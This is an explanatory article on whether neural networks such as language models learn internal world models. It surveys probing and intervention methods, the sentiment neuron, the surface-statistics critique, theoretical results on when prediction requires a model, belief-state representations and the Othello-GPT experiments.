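# Do neural networks learn world models, and how do they compare with human knowledge built from other people and experience?

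## What a world model is and how one is looked for

A world model is an internal representation of the state of some part of the world, which a system uses to predict or act. In stronger senses of the term, it also represents how that state changes. Psychologists have long used the idea to explain human thought, and engineers build world models into robots and game-playing programs. Engineers train language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to predict text, and researchers now disagree about whether this training leads the networks to represent the things the text describes.

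A network trained only on the move lists of board games, written as strings of symbols, never receives a picture of the board or a statement of the rules, yet it can learn to predict a legal next move almost every time. Its internal numbers may track which piece stands where, or they may capture only which symbols tend to follow which, in patterns rich enough to predict moves without representing the board. Similarly, a network trained on sentences about a city may correctly continue a set of walking directions because it holds something like a map, or only a record of how people write about streets. Good predictions don't show which is true, so researchers have to examine how the network arrives at its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a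 lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game.

### Next-token prediction, probes and interventions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In next-token prediction training, the network processes a stretch of text, its probabilities are compared with the token that actually follows, and its weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, are changed slightly to make that token more probable. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Older language models, called n-gram models, got their probabilities by counting how often each word followed the previous few words in a body of text. A neural network instead learns a function. *On the Semantics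 of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this function also gives probabilities for sequences that never occurred in training.

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the last layer's numbers determine the next token's probabilities. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so if a transformer tracks the position in a particular game, it must do so in its activations. A layer may have thousands of activations for each token, and they have no labels because no engineer decided what any of them should stand for.

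Researchers usually look for a world model with a probe. They run the trained network on many inputs for which they know the answer, such as the arrangement of pieces after each move, and record the activations. They then train a simple function, usually a linear one (a weighted sum), to compute the answer from those activations, and test it on fresh inputs. Belinkov (2021) reviewed this method in *Probing Classifiers* and found that it can establish less than its early users assumed. An accuracy of 87.8 per cent, to use Belinkov's example, cannot be judged high or low without a comparison. Probes can extract a good deal even from networks with random weights, so researchers compare against those, or against static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers. A flexible probe may also memorise the answers itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained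 the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it could get right only by memorising, and subtracted that score from the real one. The difference tended to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones.

Researchers train the probe separately, after the network is trained, so the network may not use the information the probe finds. This is a bigger problem, and no baseline solves it. Belinkov reports an experiment in which researchers held a linguistic property constant throughout a network's training data, so that the property was useless for the network's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the network's activations.

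Researchers therefore use a second tool, intervention, which means changing the activations while the network is running. Suppose a probe reads "white piece on this square". The researcher alters the activations until the probe reads "black piece", then lets the computation continue. If the predicted moves now fit the altered board, the network was using that information. If they stay the same, the probe may have picked up information the network doesn't use. In a transformer, though, the intervention may simply have missed some layers. Li and colleagues note that several layers can read and write the same information, so an effective intervention may have to change it in more than one.

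### State, change and cause

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He argued that thought translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events, as when an engineer builds a bridge to a design. Craik saw the same process in Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that the total follows the height of the water, even though the machine looks nothing like the sea. Craik called what the machine and the tide share a "relation-structure". A current term is structural correspondence, a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among things in the world, as between a map and a city. Craik argued that an animal with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own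 possible actions in its head could try out alternatives without the danger of acting on each one. He added that any such model, being an analogy, is bound to break down somewhere.

Craik's phrase covers several things that researchers now find it useful to distinguish, but they have not agreed on which should be called a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) still found the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" in October 2026, with the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and many kinds of predictors.

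In the weakest sense, a world model represents only the current state, such as where the pieces are on a board or where a traveller is in a city. In a stronger sense, it also represents how actions change that state. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this as $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $A_t$ is the action taken.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a system of this stronger kind and did much to popularize the term. Their program learned to drive a simulated racing car from video images. One network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A second network, the memory, learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the past and the action taken. A controller with only 867 adjustable numbers then chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. With only the compressed frame as input, the car wobbled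 and scored 632 on average. With the memory network's internal state added, it averaged 906, and the task's designers count 900 as solving it. The internal state of a network trained to predict the future was useful even without a search through possible futures. In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it into the real game.

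In the most demanding sense, a world model must represent causes. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, use the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. From recordings, a network can learn what usually follows when the robot pushes the red block, written $P(\text{next state} \mid \text{state}, \text{action})$. The robot needs to know what will happen if it decides to push the block, written $P(\text{next state} \mid \text{state}, do(\text{action}))$, which can be different. If the recordings come from an operator who pushed the red block only when it was loose, and the camera cannot show whether it is loose, the network will learn that pushed blocks move, and it will be wrong about a block that someone has glued down. According to Kori and Russo, the two agree, roughly, when every action had some chance of being taken and no hidden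 factor influenced both the action and its outcome. Choosing actions at random meets these conditions, and Ha and Schmidhuber collected their driving data from a program that did so. Nobody randomised the actions that people describe in books and on websites, so a network that learns from text starts from a weaker position on questions about causes. Kori and Russo place counterfactuals, which are judgements about what would have happened had the robot acted otherwise, a level above predicting the results of actions.

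Ha and Schmidhuber decided in advance which part of their racing program would predict the world, and trained it to do so. No part of a language model is designed to do this, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether such a part forms anyway.

### A definition that experiments can test

Li and colleagues wrote their definition of a world model for such experiments. Under this definition, a network has a world model if its computation passes through a simple, readable representation of the world. This covers only the weakest sense of the term, the representation of state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work.

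Call the world $W$. Some process of observation, $\alpha$, turns the world into input data $X$, and the network computes an output $Y$ from $X$. Now cut the network in the middle. Its first half, $f_1$, turns the input into activations $Z$, and its second half, $f_2$, turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are a simple function $g$, which reads $M$ off the activations, and a simple function $\varphi$, which describes the world in the same terms, such that for every state $w$ of the world

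$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w))).$$

The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. $W$ is a real living room, $\alpha$ is the camera, and $M$ is a floor plan with the robot's position on it. A person could mark the robot's true position on the plan by looking at the room. If a simple function of the network's activations gives the same position, the network contains a model of the room.

The word "simple" is the most important part of the definition. Without it every network would qualify, since one could choose any $g$ and call the result the model. The researcher must therefore fix the allowed functions beforehand, typically linear ones for $g$ and ones a person can state and understand for $\varphi$. Li and colleagues concede that the class of things a person can understand is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks, so a network could combine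 a world model with rules of thumb. Later studies found this combination in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves of the board game Othello.

Their worked example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The three OpenAI researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The network, an older type than the transformer, read text in order and carried forward a running summary of 4,096 numbers, each the value of one unit. It was trained without labels for praise or complaint, yet one unit, soon known as the sentiment neuron, rose with favourable text and fell with unfavourable text. A simple cut-off on this unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, against 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096. In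 the definition's terms, $W$ is the reviewers and their feelings, $\alpha$ the writing and collecting of reviews, $X$ the text, $M$ the writer's sentiment, $\varphi$ the verdict of a human labeller, and $g$ the reading of one unit's value.

That is enough to meet the bare definition, but Li and colleagues think the definition is too easy to meet, so they add tests. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function could read it directly off the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain, in roughly linear form, facts such as which capital belongs to which country. A network that receives these counts and is found to represent capitals may only have passed that information along. Another example comes from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system takes $n$ numbers to describe and only one measurement is recorded at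 each step, then under mild conditions $2n + 1$ successive measurements are enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth distortion. A network trained on such measurements might therefore appear to have discovered a hidden state that its input already contained.

Whether the sentiment neuron passes this test depends on what counts as a simple function of text. If only single bytes count, it passes, because no single byte reveals a reviewer's mood. But Radford and colleagues also report that a classifier using short word sequences reached 91.87 per cent accuracy on the same film reviews, less than half a point below the neuron. On a large set of Yelp reviews, a linear classifier using common word sequences scored 95.64 per cent, slightly better than the 95.22 per cent achieved with the network's full set of activations. Most of the sentiment was therefore available in the wording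 to any method that starts from words. The network started from bytes and without labels, which makes its result more interesting than these comparisons suggest, but it is still a modest feat of modelling.

Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if the output doesn't simply contain it either. Finding a representation of sentiment in a network trained to label reviews as happy or angry would be unsurprising, because the network needs one to produce the labels. It would be more informative to find one in a network trained to predict the next character of a review, since that character doesn't state the sentiment.

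The remaining test is whether the model is *causal*, meaning that the network uses it to produce its output. Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or at −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 it wrote enthusiastic praise of a hammock, and at −1 it wrote lines such as "A waste of time and money", although some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence. So the unit influences the tone of the output but does not determine the next character. A world model that fully determined the output would be rare, found at most in small networks trained on tasks like clock arithmetic. In general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues expect only *local* world models, which operate on only some kinds of input.

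Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from the data given to a sentiment classifier, and accuracy on one standard set of sentences barely changed, going from 91.76 to 91.87 per cent. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one that used the neuron alone. These results are evidence against the idea that the network keeps sentiment in one place, but hardly against the idea that it represents sentiment, since 100 randomly chosen units carry it too. The neuron was also removed only from the classifier's input, not from the running network, so the intervention by Radford and colleagues stands. Another result raises more doubt. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that read the network's final activations fell to 52.17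 per cent, about what guessing would give. Those activations seem to follow the tone of the last few words more closely than the writer's opinion, so Li and colleagues are being generous when they describe the neuron as a model of the writer's state of mind.

### The case for surface statistics

The rival view holds that language models rely on surface statistics, which are regularities in which words or symbols occur together. A model can use these to make predictions without representing what the words or symbols describe. The best-known statement of this view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. A language model is therefore a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, with no model of the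 world to connect its output to what the words are about. The output seems coherent because people interpret fluent text by imagining someone who meant something by it, and they find it hard not to do so even when no one did. Other researchers had also edited comprehension tests on which models scored highly, removing accidental cues to the right answers, and shown that the models had been relying on those cues.

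The view is hard to refute because it can explain success as well as failure. People who know the world wrote the text, so its statistics reflect what is true, and a system that reproduces those statistics closely enough will mostly write true sentences even with no map or board inside. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained small transformers and tested how well their predictions could be matched by rules based only on counts from the training data. Each rule keeps some of the preceding tokens, drops others and treats others as wildcards. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule might count what follows "the", any word, and "dog". There are 378 such rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. The best-fitting rule gave the same most likely next token as the transformer in 79 per cent of cases for a collection of simple children's stories and 68 per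 cent for Wikipedia.

Those figures are high for such crude rules, but Nguyen chose the best rule for each case after seeing the transformer's prediction, and calls the result a description, not an explanation. Something in the network determines that "tired" can be ignored in this case but not in others, and the rules don't identify what it is. It could be more statistics or a representation of what is happening in the story.

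Bender and colleagues go further than the evidence when they conclude that a network *cannot* contain a model of the world because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That absence is relevant to whether a network means anything by its words, but not to whether it can work out a board position, which can be computed from the list of moves alone. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) makes a similar complaint about linguists who dismiss language models as mere statistics over strings of words. It argues that a probabilistic system trained only on strings can still acquire internal structure that n-gram models lack. Researchers can investigate whether a given network has done so with probes, interventions, and out-of-distribution tests, which use cases unlike those in training, where regularities picked up from the training data should fail first.

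People, too, get much of what they know from words. Some of their knowledge comes from their own experience, but much of the rest is testimony, the philosophical term for anything one person tells another in speech or writing. Media such as newspapers, textbooks, television and social networks carry testimony and pictures from strangers to large audiences, with editors or algorithms choosing what gets through. Someone who has never left Europe knows that Sydney is on the coast only because other people have said so or shown it, and may still put it on the wrong side of Australia. The systems scientist Jay Forrester, whom Ha and Schmidhuber quote, wrote that "Nobody in his head imagines all the world, government or country" and that people have only selected concepts and relations between them. If misplacing a city or failing on an unfamiliar problem proves that a network has no model of the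 world, it must prove the same about a person.

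## Mathematical results on when prediction requires a model of the world

Different hidden causes can produce the same data. A network that fits its data perfectly may have found the true causes or a set of substitutes, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Suppose two hidden numbers determine what a camera records, and the two vary independently, each following the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that looks the same after a rotation by any angle. One could therefore describe every scene with two new numbers, each a mixture of the old ones, and account for the recordings equally well. The problem also arises without bell curves. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) cites a result that some reversible transformation turns any set of continuous hidden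 variables into independent bell-curve ones, which one can then rotate and transform back.

Something besides fit to the data must therefore favour the true causes. Zhang and colleagues propose simplicity, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions among those that fit.

### Why many tasks favour a shared representation

Zhang and colleagues consider $d$ hidden bits, each +1 or −1, that determine a longer string of observed bits. A task is any function of the observed bits, and every such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. Its degree is the number of bits in the longest product, so $x_1 + x_2x_3$ has degree 2. They define the realization degree of a solution in several steps as the sum of the steps' degrees, where the degree of a step with several outputs is the sum of its outputs' degrees. They assume that a network finds the solution with the lowest realization degree.

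A direct solution computes the answer straight from the observed bits. A two-step solution first recovers the hidden bits, using a representation $\Phi$, and then computes the answer from those. In a made-up example with six observed bits and six hidden ones, the first hidden bit is $x_1x_2x_3$, the second is $x_4x_5x_6$, and the other four are copies of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. If complexity is the number of bits in each product, with a copy counting as 1, recovering all six hidden bits has complexity 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10. If a task asks for the product of the first two hidden bits, the direct solution multiplies all six observed bits and has complexity 6, while the two-step solution has complexity 10 + 2 = 12. Zhang and colleagues prove that the direct solution is never more complex on a single task. With three tasks of this kind, however, the direct solutions have a total complexity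 of 18, while the two-step solutions share one representation and have a total of 10 + 6 = 16.

For $n$ tasks $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the general result is

$$\widehat{\deg}(h^*) - \widehat{\deg}(g \circ \Phi^*) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \deg(h_i \mid \Phi^*) - d^2.$$

The left side is the total degree of the direct solutions minus that of the solutions that share a representation. On the right, $\deg(h_i \mid \Phi^*)$ is the degree that task $i$ saves once the representation is available (4 in the example), and $d^2$ is the most that the representation itself can add. The bound is conservative, since in the example it guarantees an advantage only from ten tasks onwards, although three are enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction amounts to a very large number of tasks at once, which would put language models well past the point where sharing a representation lowers the total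 degree.

This explains why a network should learn some shared representation, but that representation could still be scrambled. If the tasks come evenly from all possible functions, every representation that preserves the information makes them equally hard on average, because each makes some tasks easy and others hard. The true hidden bits are the best representation only if tasks that are simple in terms of those bits turn up more often. With even a slight preference for such tasks, the representation that makes the tasks easiest on average recovers the true bits as the number of tasks grows without limit, except that their order and signs may differ. The proof therefore avoids non-identifiability by assuming that the network's tasks tend to be simple functions of the real causes. This assumption is plausible for text, since people write about cats and streets more than about arbitrary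 mixtures of the two.

The result also assumes that the learner finds the simplest solution exactly and that some tasks have degree 1, meaning that they output hidden bits themselves, although Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need such tasks. The network's architecture must also suit the tasks, because a function that is simple for one kind of network may be complex for another. The assumption that least fits ordinary text is that the observed data completely determine the hidden state, since a newspaper report, for example, leaves out most of what happened.

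When the conditions hold, recovering the hidden bits improves predictions outside the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues consider training data in which only a few hidden bits are ever −1, and then test on all combinations of the bits. For certain tasks with answers of +1 or −1, a direct solution that fits the training data perfectly has a mean squared error above 1 on the test, which is worse than answering 0 every time, while a solution built on the recovered bits makes no errors.

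### Tracking a state that the data only hint at

When the data don't determine the hidden state, a predictor does best by keeping a probability for each possible state and revising it after every observation. For example, a bus might be late on 80 per cent of days when there are roadworks and on 20 per cent of days when the road is clear. The road's condition stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.9. A passenger who can't see the road starts with even odds that there are roadworks.

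The first bus is late. That is four times as likely with roadworks as without, so the probability of roadworks that day rises to 0.8. For the next day it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second bus is late too, which raises the probability for that day to

$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 0.92,$$

and for the third day it is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1, or about 0.84. The passenger should therefore expect a late third bus with a probability of about 0.70. If the second bus had been on time, the probability of roadworks on the third day would be 0.43. If the first had been on time and the second late, it would be 0.57. Counting late buses is not enough, because the order matters.

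Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call such a set of probabilities a belief state. They write the update as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities. The entry of the table $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the process, when in state $i$, produces observation $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

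To predict the whole future as well as possible, a predictor needs the belief state or something that carries the same information. It may merge hidden states that lead to identical futures. Different hidden processes can also generate the same stream of observations, so the observations still may not determine which process produced them. A transformer has less reason than the passenger to keep a running estimate, because it can reread the entire log at every step. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one anyway.

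Shai and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from artificial processes with known hidden states. One process had three states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. A linear function of the 64 activations at the network's last layer reproduced the fractal. The pattern sharpened during training, and it collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

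A second process produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether the first two differed. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol, so a network could predict that symbol without distinguishing them. The trained network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but followed distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues could read these belief states only by combining the activations of all layers, which suggests that the network drops distinctions not needed to predict the next symbol before it produces its output.

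These artificial languages contain nothing except the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. An existing language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. From one token to the next, the direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text. An ideal observer with access to the writing model picked the active direction correctly 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the smaller transformer picked it correctly 57.7 per cent of the time and recovered the ideal observer's probabilities with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

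Jerpelea trained the comparison network on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight instead of moving around the ring, and on the same test documents it still reached 0.41 and 52 per cent. Most of the student's score therefore came from recognising a direction by the words it produced, and only a little from having learned how the directions follow one another. The student's activations give better evidence that it learned the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a circle, the true one fitted these activations best, even when Jerpelea used only passages from before the first switch. In the comparison network, the true order ranked far from the top.

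### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent (a system that acts) is competent at enough multi-step goals, one can reconstruct a predictive model of its environment from its choices. This is a world model in the stronger sense, which covers how actions change the state.

The result assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

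The proof works by offering the agent either-or choices. Suppose a robot's attempts to grasp a cup succeed with some unknown probability. The robot may press the left button, and then its goal is that at most three of the next ten attempts succeed, or the right button, and then more than three must succeed. A competent robot presses the button that goes with the likelier outcome. If the experimenter repeats the question with thresholds other than three, the robot switches buttons at some point, and that point lies near the number of successes to expect. Dividing it by ten gives an estimate of the probability. For a general agent, let $p$ be the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ the estimate. Richens and colleagues show that

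$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For an outcome with even odds and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Greater depth can offset even a high failure rate. But for an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the outcome is possible.

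The result does not hold at depth 1, where goals are immediate. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at these goals, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability, because they show at most which action is more likely to succeed. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

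In this theorem, "contain" means only that the agent's choices determine the model. Richens and colleagues are explicit that this does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right button for each either-or question would contain the model in this sense. The result still improves on the older "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite for the claim that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem would count a policy of doing the same thing in every state as a model.

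An agent with only one goal needs to learn much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a reward summed over time carries $n \log m$ bits of information about the world, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full table of transition probabilities has 2,000 entries.

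*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half, and to worlds the agent can't fully see. Cifuentes calls the second extension "somewhat counterintuitive" because it holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the real states, so the agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. It does best by making the first choice correctly and then moving at random for as long as necessary. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world. The extension is therefore poor support for the idea that a system that sees only part of the world must reconstruct the rest.

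Requiring competence at every goal is also unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that always makes the same choice in the same state for a given goal can't keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 1 as goals get deeper. They replace the global guarantee with local ones. If an agent performs perfectly on goals that test a single transition, up to depth 49, the error for that transition is at most 0.01. The bound of Richens and colleagues allows an error of about 0.10 for a transition with probability 0.5. The local guarantee doesn't cover transitions the agent wasn't tested on. People are also competent in some areas and not others, so someone who finds the way to work every day may not know what is two streets off the route.

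### Recovering meaning from text

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). Their learner can make any number of queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. They call the answers assertions, after the lines in computer programs that check whether a result is as expected. Programmers mostly write checks that pass, so a large enough collection of code would supply many such answers.

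Assertions are enough if every expression has the same meaning wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal in value to the expression it was given, and it stores that string's position. "2+2" and "4" then get the same number. The method can fail when meaning varies with context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number $M$, which may be infinite, and whose programs test whether some number $n$ is less than $M$. After any finite number of questions, if every $n$ it has tested is below $M$, the learner can't tell a large $M$ from an infinite one and will be wrong about some larger $n$.

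This standard allows no errors, however large $n$ gets. For $n$ up to a fixed limit, a short series of questions can reveal all that matters about $M$. A human programmer with only the same answers would face the same limit, so the theorem doesn't show a difference between people and networks. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar limit is likely. In experiments with artificial languages, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) found that trained language models learned relations between meanings when those meanings were independent of context and did worse when they weren't.

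*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a more hopeful result, which depends on assumptions about how speakers choose sentences. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The paper begins with an unrealistic speaker who picks at random among the sentences they believe. After "John has at least two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to add "John has at least one cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are true whenever John has at least two cats. After "John has at least one cat", the speaker is less likely to add "John has at least two cats" than to repeat the first sentence, because some speakers who say "at least one" believe that John has only one cat. One can therefore tell from the probabilities of texts which sentence entails which.

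Real speakers also avoid stating the obvious. Merrill and colleagues therefore define speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. For such speakers, sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)},$$

where $p$ is the probability of a text and $\$$ marks its end. Roughly, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. The proof needs speakers who are truthful about their beliefs and try to be informative, but their beliefs may be false. An ideal model of their text would therefore reveal what follows from what, and it could do so without revealing which sentences are true.

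The amount of data required is a serious obstacle. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by simple counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text. For ten-word sentences, it would take about $10^{17}$. A neural network doesn't have to count sentences, but the equation depends on the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. That happens so rarely that training does little to make a network's estimate of the probability accurate.

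Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and the Llama family. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment above chance, and more accurate language models did better, but only when its direction was reversed, because entailed sentences were more likely than the theory predicts. People are much more redundant than Grice's principles suggest. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them, where the theory would allow at most about one in 100,000. The original direction worked better for pairs that depended on "and" or "or". The models' probabilities clearly carry information about entailment, but anyone using it would need labelled examples to know which direction of the test to apply.

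### Equal predictions from different networks

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied networks trained to predict the next move of a random walk on a grid from the moves so far. Each walk had to reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 steps. The walker's position and the time elapsed are enough to predict the whole rest of the walk, but predicting only the next move requires less information. With obstacles in certain places, for instance, three different positions give the same odds for the next move but lead to different futures.

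Transformers trained on these walks represented position and time anyway. A linear probe could read both after the network's first stage of mixing information between tokens, and later stages used them to compute the probabilities of the next move. Recurrent networks, the older type in which Radford and colleagues found the sentiment neuron, did not separate out position in this way. They predicted the moves just as well, so the accuracy of the predictions could not have revealed the difference.

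Zhang and colleagues prove that it is possible to recover the true causes under certain conditions, and Richens and colleagues prove that a model of the world is necessary under different ones. These conditions include unlimited tasks, perfectly simple solutions and bounded failure on every goal, and no trained network is known to meet them exactly. Even if a network did, the proof by Richens and colleagues would show that its choices determine a model of the world, but not how its activations are organised.

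## Experiments with networks trained on board games

Board games are useful for studying world models because researchers know exactly what a model of the game would have to contain. They can compute the true position after every move and check any predicted move against the rules. If a network receives only the moves, and a probe (a separate model trained to predict the position from the network's activations) can recover the board, then either the network or the probe computed the position.

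### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but the record of moves lists only the squares where players put new discs.

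Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on such records. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing about the tokens indicated that C4 is next to C5. The training data were 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on about 112,000 human championship games, had an error rate of 5.17 per cent.

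Memorisation can't explain the first result. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with a disc on C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences that were not in its training data, the network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer, compared with at least 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, got the error down to 1.7 per cent. On the untrained network its error was at least 25.4 per cent, so training had clearly added information about the board. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself. The network might hold only half-processed information,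 which the probe finishes processing.

The intervention is better evidence. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, chose one disc, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified it as a different colour. The next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth onwards. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In a further 1,000 cases, where no legal game can reach the edited board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment.

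The network's predictions fitted the rules of Othello even on impossible boards, which no training game could have included. Each of these boards differed from a reachable one by a single disc, so most of the position was still familiar. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probing result to hearing something call out legal moves in a game you are playing, then finding two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that matches your board. The intervention is like moving a seed and hearing the next call change to fit.

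### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so the same rule for legal moves works for both players. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

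The gap has a mathematical explanation. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and the turn is +1 for Black and −1 for White, then a disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum reproduces this product, so the probe would fail to read the colour even from a network that stored both numbers perfectly.

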